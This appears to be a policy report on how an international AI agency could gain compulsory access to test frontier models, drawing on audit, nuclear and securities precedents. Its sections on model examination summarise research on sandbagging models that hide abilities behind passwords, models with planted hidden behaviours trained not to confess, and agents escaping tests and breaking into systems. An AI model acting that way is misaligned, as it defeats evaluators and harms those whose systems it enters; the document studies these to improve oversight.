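Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but many observers thought Beijing did not want foreigners reading their auditors' files. If so, the companies with the most sensitive files avoided inspection by leaving.

The first inspections took place in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. More than 30 of the Board's staff spent nine weeks examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December the Board announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding.

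The results, published in May 2023, showed serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits examined and three of the four from PwC Hong Kong. The Board's chair called this unacceptable but not unexpected in a place that nobody had inspected before. The Board examined only eight audits and picks ones that look risky, so the rates do not describe Chinese auditing as a whole. Still, American investors had relied for years on audits that no American inspector could check. In November 2023 the Board also fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

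The December 2022 finding still appears to stand in late 2026, so no Chinese company is currently on course for removal under the Act. Congress has meanwhile cut the period before removal from three years to two, so a new refusal would threaten companies sooner. The arrangement was also at risk from the American side in 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to abolish the Board and move its work to the SEC. Opponents warned that the Board's agreements with foreign governments, including China's, might not survive, but the proposal was left out of the final bill.

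The threat of removing Chinese companies from US stock exchanges opened China's audit firms to US inspection in 20 months, after subpoenas and fines had failed to do so for a decade. The threat worked because the companies wanted something only the United States could offer, and because Congress kept it in place long enough for Beijing to believe it. Beijing also had other reasons to settle in 2022, including a property slump and a weak economy that made foreign capital more valuable.

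### Which parts would carry over to AI

Requests between AI authorities would be much more one-sided than those between securities regulators. Nearly every country has banks and brokers, so a securities regulator that helps another expects to need help itself later. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so those two countries would receive most of the requests and make few, except to each other. A reciprocity test like the SEC's would give them an easy reason to decline. IOSCO's memorandum would also still work if almost any one member left, but if the United States stayed out of an AI equivalent, the other members could exchange little information about the models that concern them most.

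Because there are only six or seven leading developers, a supervisory college for each would be easy to organise, and its members would come to know the company well. But the home supervisor in a bank's college has legal powers over the bank, whereas CAISI, the nearest American equivalent, knows only what developers agree to show it. An American official who learned that a model had escaped from a test would also have a reason to keep quiet, as the Icelandic supervisor did, because foreign governments might respond by restricting the product.

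AI authorities also have no common set of records. An authority making a request under the memorandum has to name the laws that may have been broken, and most countries have no AI safety law to name. IOSCO found a similar problem with companies that trade crypto-assets. Regulators make "relatively limited" use of existing channels for sharing information about these companies, which IOSCO attributed to countries still writing their rules. AI laws would have to make developers keep comparable test reports and incident logs, and let each authority collect evidence for the others. They would not have to define identical offences, since the memorandum works without them.

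AI regulators largely lack the power to collect evidence for a foreign regulator. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but Article 91 lets it demand information only to check compliance with the Act itself. The Commission could therefore pass on information it already had, but it could not question a developer on behalf of Japan or Brazil. The British AI Security Institute has no power to compel developers at all, and IOSCO's screeners would reject an applicant without such powers.

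Foreign securities regulators might already be able to obtain some AI documents through existing agreements. Misleading investors is a securities matter, and the SEC can use its powers against any company on behalf of a foreign securities regulator. If a developer sold shares abroad while hiding a serious incident, the regulator there could ask the SEC for the incident records. It would need the SEC's consent before using them for anything unrelated to the case, such as a safety review. The request would also require a real suspicion that the company deceived investors, so regulators could not use it for routine checks.

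Security secrets would cause more trouble than they do in finance. A foreign regulator that reads confidential bank records seldom threatens national security. An AI developer's files may describe how to bypass a model's safeguards or how well the model finds weaknesses in software, and a government could cite the national interest to withhold almost any of them. The audit agreement's rule that inspectors may read certain items without copying them would help with documents. But China's state-owned companies were able to leave the American exchanges, and a developer doing secret work for its government might similarly keep its most capable models off foreign markets.

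Evidence is the hardest part of this system to apply to AI. A bank statement is the same whoever collects it, so a regulator in Kenya can safely leave the work to one in Spain, but the result of a model test depends on the testers' skill, the number of attempts and the questions they think of during testing. If a host state's testers reported that a model could not help anyone build a weapon, a foreign authority would have no way to tell whether the model lacked that ability or the testers had not tried hard enough, so it would have to repeat the test or take part in it.

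The 2016 memorandum defines information broadly enough to include data in any form, so a regulator could argue that such wording covers a copy of a model's weights, but hardly any government would let a foreign authority have that copy. The audit inspections are closer to what model testing needs, because the Board's own staff choose what to examine and can follow up on what they find. However, the inspectors only read documents and question people, whereas an AI evaluator would have to run the model, the developer's most valuable asset, probably on the developer's own computers.

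## Examining a model without exposing its secrets

An examiner who runs a developer's model may learn how to misuse it or how to build a competing one. With deeper access, the examiner usually learns more about the model's dangers, but a leak would also do more harm.

### Testing through an API

An examiner with ordinary API access can show that a model will help write malicious software, or that a particular trick gets past its safeguards, but failing to find such behaviour proves much less. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that prompting can only set a lower bound on the worst a model might do, because nobody can try every prompt. There are far more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe.

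Safeguards add to the uncertainty because an examiner may not be able to tell whether a model cannot answer or is refusing to. Evaluators therefore ask for a version without safeguards. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR API access to GPT-5.6 Sol with and without safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR (2026) published.

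A version of the model without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who broke through them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that a dishonest examiner could also use this version to plan a cyberattack.

The raw reasoning can matter a lot. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted hidden biases in models and had an AI agent look for them. When the agent could only send prompts, it succeeded much more often with models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). An authority that receives only final answers would miss these clues.

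### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. An examiner can use it to check whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

Che and colleagues took a small Llama model that correctly answered 70 percent of a set of questions on hazardous biology and tested eight methods for erasing such knowledge. The most successful one lowered the score to 26 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompting attack raised it to just 28 percent, so an examiner with only an API would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best attack that altered the model itself brought the score back to 66 percent.

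Models that deliberately do badly on tests, a behaviour researchers call "sandbagging", are harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The other team spent 160 hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining activations, and classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

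Training on a single correct example was enough to make the sandbagging models perform at their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team could not reliably tell the two apart. Fine-tuning may therefore be better for showing what a model can do than for proving that somebody hid its abilities. The contest involved few models and one team of examiners, so the scores are only a rough guide.

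Examiners can fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. But the resulting model may be more dangerous than the original, and others could learn from the examiners' training examples how to remove the original's safeguards.

### Activations and weights

Access to activations helps less consistently. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could find hidden behaviours planted in 56 models, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from about 40 to 47 percent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained hardest not to confess.

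The agent in that study was a fairly small model that often ignored its tools or followed false leads, so skilled people might have learned more from the activations. The best prompting tool let the agent make the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which a commercial API may not allow. An authority could gain a lot by requesting such features specifically. Activations seem most useful when the examiner distrusts the model's replies, as Goyal and colleagues found when they simulated a developer that faked the replies.

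An examiner might be able to reconstruct parts of the model from activations and related data. With a copy of the weights, the examiner doesn't need to reconstruct anything, can run every test described so far without the developer seeing them, and can preserve the model as it was on the day of an incident. But the weights don't show how the company trained the model or which filters and tools are used with it.

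A single leak of the weights would expose the whole model, and nobody could recall the copies. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case in which an outside evaluator had received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret.

### Training records and staff interviews

To find out why a model misbehaved, an examiner needs access to the developer's records and staff. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that an outside regulator investigating an incident typically has only the model's inputs and outputs. A business that uses the model also has logs and a record of what its agents did, while the developer holds the training history. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes to investigate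 incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

Training records can show how much hazardous material the model learned from, and transcripts of the developer's own tests can show whether a low score came from a real limit in the model or weak testing. But neither records nor staff can reveal abilities the company never looked for.

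The main leak here would be know-how. Examiners remember what engineers tell them, and those who work with several developers may pass on methods without meaning to. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research bars Apollo from publishing what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects secrets, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a damaging statement that Apollo cannot prove another way. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

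### Testing without releasing the weights

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer testing on the developer's premises because the weights and training data never leave. Other industries already use escorts, supervised reading rooms, accounts that close automatically and bans on wireless connections for visitors' devices. However, Tlaie and Farrell expect governments to resist foreign examiners on their territory for fear of espionage. The examiner also has to work on the developer's machines, where the developer may be able to watch the tests.

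A secure enclave protects both the developer and the examiner. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to read. In a 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions on subjects from weapons to self-harm. The chip encrypted everything in the enclave's memory and signed a digital fingerprint of the software running there, so that each side could check the software before sending anything. Google then sent the weights, and AVERI, an American auditing nonprofit, sent the questions. The enclave ran the test and released the encrypted answers, which AVERI decrypted and graded.

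The pilot improved on a 2024 trial that used five test items and GPT-2, a model then five years old. But an enclave keeps the questions secret only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against the examiner. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the company that should not see the questions, and its own services checked the fingerprint. AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code.

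Enclaves would be harder to use for the largest models, which run on many linked chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that trusted results from one chip may not give auditors enough information, and that chips need better protection against physical tampering. A developer has physical access to the chips in its own data centre.

Both sides in the pilot also had to approve the code before it ran. This requirement suits a fixed test better than an investigation in which each question depends on the last answer. A developer could block a test by withholding approval, so a law that relied on enclaves would need a deadline and somebody to settle disputes.

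Fixed question lists expose less confidential information. In 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The examiner learns only what it asks about and has to trust the answers. A company that gives a false answer to a voluntary checklist mainly risks its reputation, but it can be fined for a false answer to an Article 91 request.

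Developers can also give trusted examiners more access than others. Anthropic plans three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while METR, in the highest tier, works much like an employee. A public authority could use similar tiers but would have to choose the examiners itself. Background checks alone would not prevent every leak, because many of the leaks that Tlaie and Farrell describe are accidents, such as an evaluator leaving login details in an unsecured folder.

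### Checking that it is the right model

A developer that has to submit a model for testing could submit a safer or weaker one instead. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking the submitted model's hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. If anyone changes the file, the code changes. The developer would have to register the code when it released the model, or the examiner would have nothing to compare it with.

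A matching hash proves that the examiner has the right file, but the company's servers might use a different one to answer customers. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets out a way to check this when the examiner has the weights. The examiner collects replies as an ordinary customer, then runs the genuine model and calculates how likely it would be to write each word. Replies that the genuine model would rarely write point to a substitute. Honest companies run their models with different settings, so the examiner has to accept a range of versions. A company that uses the substitute for only a few requests is the hardest to catch.

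The check is much less certain without the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tests several methods against dishonest providers, including ones that try to evade benchmark tests. Enclaves might make the check more certain. Under the scheme in *Attestable Audits* (2025), an enclave tests a model and publishes the result in a public register, and customers can verify that they are using the audited model. The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1.

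None of this helps with an unreleased model, because it has no customers. For agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, an examiner would need the developer's records of which weights its machines had loaded during the break-in, and an order to preserve those weights.

### Who keeps the logs

A developer that records the examiner's prompts might train its model on them, even by accident, and the model's later scores would then be unreliable. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. If a developer promises to keep no logs, the examiner has to trust that promise, and the developer can break it by mistake.

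The Commission can have logging disabled, which deals with this problem. But the developer could then no longer tell whether an examiner was testing the model's hacking skills or using them to attack somebody, and it might not notice if a thief used the examiner's password.

The developer could detect some kinds of abuse without seeing the prompts, by recording who logged in, when, and how much data left its servers. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while test answers are tiny, so a cap on outgoing data would make it hard to copy the weights in bulk. Tlaie and Farrell recommend such limits.

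Misuse of the answers is harder to spot without reading them. An independent body could keep the full logs encrypted and open them only if there were grounds for suspicion. The EU's implementing regulation does not provide for this, but the Commission could perhaps include it in the conditions of an access request.

### Duties of confidentiality

The EU's founding treaties forbid officials to reveal business secrets, even after they leave their jobs. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts have the same duties under the European Commission's implementing regulation, and the Commission can end an expert's appointment if their security becomes inadequate.

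If the Commission asks a developer to mark the confidential parts of its documents and the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat them as not confidential. Before disclosing something that a developer calls secret, the Commission must give the developer a week to object, though it can overrule the objection. A developer that suffers a loss through an unlawful leak can sue the EU for compensation.

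The IAEA's safeguards agreements require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and, with narrow exceptions, not to pass what it learns to other states. Governments can also refuse particular inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality, under which OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. When a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, a special commission considers the case. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company would have to seek compensation elsewhere, for example from the US government under the American implementing law.

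Such rules are hard to maintain when many governments receive the results. Journalists often quote the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran the same day the agency sends them to its members. A report describing how to bypass a model's safeguards would need far fewer readers. An AI agency might tell its members only whether the model passed, and give the details to the developer and its host state.

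### The risk of a leak to a rival state

Governments that host developers could object to all inspections on the grounds that they risk exposing a model's weights and might find nothing dangerous. A rival state that obtained the weights of a leading model could run it without safeguards or use it for cyberattacks, and no later sanction would undo the loss. Inspectors might secretly work for an intelligence service, as some Americans on UNSCOM's teams in Iraq did.

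One reply is that spies already have reason to target AI companies, whose employees and cloud providers handle the weights every day. A few examiners working on the company's own machines, under the same controls, would add little to that risk. This argument is weaker if some examiners come from the rival state, since a developer would be unlikely to give such people similar access. A right to reject individual inspectors, like the one IAEA members have, would help. But it could also leave American and Chinese laboratories open only to examiners from third countries, whose governments might come under pressure from either side.

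Inspections could also make theft less likely by exposing poor security. The summer's incidents showed that developers could not always contain their own agents, and a company that can't do that may also be bad at keeping thieves out. Until the company fixes a weakness, though, attackers who obtained the inspector's report could use it to break in.

The objection is therefore strongest against giving an international agency its own copy of the weights or free access to research on training methods. Technical controls cannot stop an examiner from remembering a training method. The objection is much weaker against tests on the developer's premises or in an enclave, because an examiner testing whether a model can help make a weapon needs the model's answers and has little use for details of how it was trained.

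Even an enclave depends on trust between states. The main systems use chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are all American companies. A Chinese developer would have to believe that the US government could not force these companies to help it read the model's weights, and an American developer would be unlikely to load its model onto Chinese chips. If each country insisted on its own hardware, a foreign examiner would have to trust chips from the country under inspection.

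## Ways an international AI agency could gain compulsory access through its member states

A safe way of testing a model, such as a secure enclave, is no use to an agency if the developer can turn its examiners away. Existing regulators and inspectors deal with this problem in quite different ways:

| Body | Who must comply | What starts a demand | Notice | What officials may see | Who can stop it | Cost of refusing |
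|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A need to check compliance, or a systemic risk | A deadline in each request | Documents, answers and the model, up to its weights | EU courts | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; in serious cases, loss of the EU market |
| IAEA, under the Additional Protocol | States that have accepted the Protocol | The agency's own questions about a state | 24 hours; two hours or less during a visit to the same site | Buildings, records, environmental samples | In practice, the host state | Finding by the Board, referral to the Security Council |
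| OPCW, in a challenge inspection | 193 member states | An accusation by another member | 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 hours before entry | What the two sides negotiate | Three quarters of the Executive Council | Report to all members, loss of rights, referral to the Security Council |
| Securities regulators | Firms and witnesses, under their own country's law | A suspected breach of another country's securities law | None fixed | Bank and brokerage records, ownership records, witness statements | The regulator that receives the request, or its courts | Local penalties for firms; possible suspension from IOSCO for regulators |
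| US audit inspectors | Firms that audit companies listed in the United States | A regular inspection cycle | Dates arranged beforehand | Work papers and staff | The foreign government | Clients lose their American listing after two years |

The AI Office and the American audit board can make demands of a foreign company directly because the company wants to do business in their territory. An international AI agency would have no market or stock exchange of its own, so its members would have to supply the leverage. They could do this in six ways, and one treaty could combine several.

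### Implementing laws and a national authority

Nuclear and chemical inspectors depend on national laws, and an AI agency could too. Member states would sign a treaty obliging them to provide access. Each would then pass an implementing law that placed duties on developers and gave a national authority the power to enter premises, demand records and punish obstruction. To see a model, the agency would ask the national authority, which would deal with the company.

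An AI treaty could be short and quicker to negotiate if it left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this with the IAEA, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, notes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But separate agreements also let an influential country bargain for lighter terms, as Saudi Arabia did with the IAEA.

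This approach is most likely to fail in national parliaments, many of which may pass an incomplete law or none, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty could avoid this by admitting a country only after reviewers have checked its laws, as IOSCO does with securities regulators.

The United States has no such law for AI, but Congress has a proposal it could build on. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) summarises a discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, under which private auditors licensed by CAISI would audit the most advanced models twice a year. An implementing law could let the agency's examiners join those audits or read the results.

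### Joint inspections led by national officials

In a joint inspection, officials of the host state enter under their own law and bring the agency's examiners with them. The agency proposes a question and a test plan, the national authority obtains the company's consent or a warrant, and the two teams work together. American audit inspectors often work this way abroad, and in Europe the IAEA shares equipment and tasks with Euratom's inspectors.

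Governments that worry about their companies' secrets would probably prefer to have domestic regulators examine developers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe the domestic regulator as a "firewall" between developers and the international body. They think technical secrets would probably spread if international staff examined the most advanced companies. Their agency would therefore examine a company only when its home state asked, mainly to help countries that cannot afford a capable regulator. This means its examiners would work mostly in the countries with the least AI development.

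A firewall can also let a host state hide bad findings. A state that led every inspection could choose easy tests or give the agency a summary that understated the problems. To prevent this, the agency's own staff would have to choose the tests, as the American audit board chose which Chinese audits to read, and be free to publish a separate opinion.

The choice of staff would also be contentious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says it affects both the security risk and whether governments will accept the system. One option is a technical body with staff from some of the member countries, but this could revive the suspicions of spying that surrounded UNSCOM.

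### National powers used at the agency's request

Under an arrangement like IOSCO's, the agency would rely on its members' regulators instead of sending inspectors. Each regulator would obtain the documents the agency asked for and pass them on, as securities regulators do for one another. Each member would first change its law so that its regulator could collect evidence for the agency even when nobody had broken a domestic rule.

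Access through member states could start with a few regulators and a memorandum instead of a treaty. The US SAFE WEB Act already lets the FTC help some international organisations in consumer cases.

National AI laws differ in what they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU and South Korea identify the models they cover by a property of the model itself, combined with a numerical threshold. Most of the others use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. A model that the South Korean ministry could ask about might therefore fall outside the law in a neighbouring country. The memorandum could partly solve this by setting one threshold for requests, whatever each country's other rules said.

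The method also suits documents much better than tests, whose results depend on who ran them.

### Authority granted directly over firms

States could instead give the agency power over companies, as the members of Euratom did in 1957. The treaty would bind developers without national laws to implement it. The agency would send its demands directly to them, a court named in the treaty would hear their objections, and national police or bailiffs would enforce the result.

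*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an international organisation that would start as a forum for debate and take on more regulation as support grew. It predicted that states would at first be reluctant to delegate decisions that affect national security, but concluded that a body with binding powers to make and enforce rules and settle disputes would be the better regulator.

Few governments outside Europe have accepted anything like this, and in the United States it might be unconstitutional. The law professor John Yoo argued in 1998 that chemical weapons inspectors exercise government power over Americans without being appointed as the Constitution requires. That argument is doubtful for the chemical weapons treaty, because American officials obtain the warrants and escort the inspectors. It would be much stronger against an agency that issued its own orders to companies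 in California.

### Inspection as the price of market access

Countries can also make inspection a condition of doing business with them, and civil aviation has a version of this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments to check whether each has put in place eight elements of a safety oversight system, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. ICAO cannot punish a country that falls short, but other governments can.

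The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and in May 2021 it found that Mexico's did not. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the US but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law.

Trager and colleagues propose an international AI agency that would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The agency would need no treaty powers, because members would enforce the standard through their own trade laws. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could begin and use trade to draw in the rest.

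One option would make enforcing the import ban a condition of certification. Each country normally hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this option, a member that didn't enforce the ban would lose its own certificate, so members would enforce it by default. But the whole system could collapse if a few large markets left.

Certifying a government lets the agency examine the regulator's work but doesn't give it access to any model. For the agency to get that access, members would have to demand that certified countries also admit its testers. Trager and colleagues consider tying trade to the monitoring of individual companies, but warn that other states would see this as imposing foreign law on them and that it could make certification less attractive.

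Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A ban would work best against companies that need local customers, payment services and cloud providers, and worst against models whose weights anyone can download.

### A Security Council mandate

The UN Security Council could order access even in a country that had joined no AI treaty. It would first have to decide that the situation threatened international peace, as it did with Iraq.

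The UN Security Council can also require every country to change its laws. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every government to give itself the power to inspect AI developers.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto any resolution that threatened their own companies. The Council is therefore most likely to mandate access to a developer based outside those five countries that worried both Washington and Beijing. Even then, a mandate would not by itself secure access. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years despite a binding resolution, and the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 depends largely on what governments report about themselves.

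### How far published proposals go

Most proposals stop well short of compulsory access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes several levels of monitoring. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or an agency could check their regulation. At the most intrusive level, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on, and they say only that their proposed organisation might monitor compliance. To persuade countries to take part, they suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on joining, or restricting imports from countries without certification. Four of the eleven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such an agency would inspect.

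In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI said that governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend an agency with inspectors at that stage. Its recommendations led to the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

MIRI's draft treaty goes much further because it aims to stop dangerous development altogether. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 calculations and prohibit those above 10^24, which is a hundredth of the Californian law's 10^26 threshold. The treaty would also apply to any group of computers as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors would mainly have to find out how many chips a country has and what they are running, which is closer to nuclear accounting than to judging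 whether a finished model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that visits to data centres can often replace monitoring technology that is not yet ready.

MIRI has published two voting rules for approving inspections. In its summary, an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China decides unanimously, including on challenge inspections, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. *Article III* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, instead lets a majority of a larger council approve an inspection. Neither rule is as favourable to inspectors as the Chemical Weapons Convention's.

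*Article I* on the If Anyone Builds It website requires members to help with, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to prevent the forbidden work in countries that do not join. These measures could include trade sanctions and conceivably much harsher action. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who wrote the MIRI proposal, concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

The United States and China have started with something far more modest, agreeing in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed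 on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Neither government has announced a right to inspect the other's developers, and for now each decides what to tell the other. The incident channel could still help a future agency, since a report of an escaped model would give inspectors something specific to ask about.

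### One request, from incident to result

Suppose Canada and Brazil have joined an AI treaty, and Canada has passed a law to implement it. AI agents enter the booking system of several Brazilian hospitals, and the hospitals' logs suggest that the agents came from a test by a developer in Toronto. The developer says it has corrected the fault. The agency wants to know whether the model, which is not on sale, would do it again.

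| Date | Step | Who could refuse | What the treaty or law could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agency's director approves a request for access and sends it to Canada's national authority | Other governments, if the treaty lets them vote; Canada, on grounds of national security | Requests go ahead unless three quarters of members object; Canada must explain a refusal and offer an alternative |
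| 1 March | The national authority orders the developer to preserve the weights and logs | The developer, by deleting them or claiming the law does not cover the model | Rules that cover unreleased models; prison for deleting evidence |
| 3 March | The authority asks for consent, then for a warrant | The developer, then the judge | A warrant that needs neutral criteria, not proof of wrongdoing |
| 8 March | The agency's examiners arrive | Canada, by rejecting them or delaying visas | A list of examiners approved in advance |
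| 9 March | The two sides negotiate terms | The developer, by offering only an API with the safeguards on | A deadline of 24 March, after which a technical panel decides |
| 25 March | Testing begins | The developer, by supplying another model or a slow connection | Comparison with the preserved weights; minimum technical standards |

The test takes place 24 days after the request, which is also how long Iran could have delayed access under the 2015 nuclear deal. The preservation order on the first day is therefore probably the most important step. It also doesn't require a foreign official to enter the building.

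The examiners work on the developer's computers, where they rebuild the February test inside a closed copy of the hospital system and run the agent 200 times. If it breaks out in nine runs, the correction has failed. The developer gets a week to identify secrets in the report. The agency then tells all members that the agents can still escape, but describes the method only to Canada and the developer.

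The agency cannot order the developer to do anything, so Canada has to forbid further tests with internet access until the developer fixes the fault. If Canada does nothing, the agency can report Canada to the other members, who can decide whether to restrict the developer's products.

If the agent never escapes in 200 runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a developer that ran the agent 1,000 times might see 15 escapes. The agency could fairly report that it had found no escapes, but not that the model was safe.

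### The same request to a country outside the treaty

If the developer is in San Francisco and the United States has not joined, the request fails on 1 March because no national authority has a duty to act on it. The agency can write to the developer, which may agree to a test on its own terms or not reply.

A regulator in a member state such as Brazil could use national law to demand records from an AI developer's local office, if there is one, and a Brazilian court could ask a US court for evidence under 28 U.S.C. § 1782. The agency itself might not qualify for that help. The US Supreme Court ruled in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022) that the section covers only foreign or international bodies that exercise governmental authority to decide cases, and an agency that only investigates may not be one. Either way, this route would be unlikely to lead to a test of the developer's model.

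The agency would have a better chance of gaining access if the developer had run its test on rented servers in a member state such as Norway. The data centre would be subject to Norwegian law, so officials could order its operator to preserve the data stored there. But the operator might hold only encrypted files, and the developer could have moved the model back to the United States within hours.

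Otherwise, members could restrict the company's other products until it allowed a test. If they were unwilling, the agency would have to rely on the hospitals' logs and perhaps some of the company's documents, without a test. It could report publicly that it did not know whether the agents would escape again.

### If the states with the leading developers stay out

One obstacle to any plan for compulsory access is that a few states host nearly all the leading developers and can decline to join the agency. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but that is a much smaller commitment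 than admitting foreign inspectors.

The nuclear treaty was easier for the great powers to accept than an AI agency would be, because its inspections fell on other countries. An AI agency would do its most important inspections in the most powerful countries. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers also shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, while the leading states' interests in AI diverge.

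After signing a treaty, an American president would still need two thirds of the Senate to ratify it, and both houses of Congress would have to pass an implementing law. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, although the United States had helped negotiate it and was the first country to sign. A later government can also withdraw, as the United States did from the Iran nuclear deal.

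A treaty without the main host states might make matters worse. Its members would inspect their own, mostly smaller developers while the largest ones faced no new inspections, and some developers might move to a country outside the treaty.

States that host AI developers may join an agency if their companies would otherwise lose customers. China admitted American audit inspectors only when its companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. But the United States was the larger market in that dispute, and few American businesses depended on Chinese auditors. Many companies in Europe, Japan and Brazil now use American AI models every day, so banning those models would hurt them too. The United States has also threatened tariffs over foreign rules that affect its technology companies.

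As a milder measure, members could keep only new models off their markets until the agency had tested them. Customers would lose little by waiting a few weeks, and developers eager to sell would have a reason to cooperate. If the EU, India and Japan all did this, the largest American developers would probably accept testing rather than delay their sales there. The measure would not cover models that a company never meant to release, such as those involved in the summer's break-ins.

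Controlling the supply of advanced chips would put more pressure on other countries to accept inspection than on the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes backing an international agency with an agreement that controls the spread of these chips, building on existing export controls. Those controls are largely American, so they would do little to make the United States accept inspection. The Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that American developers need, but both depend on American military support and would be unlikely to threaten to cut off supplies.

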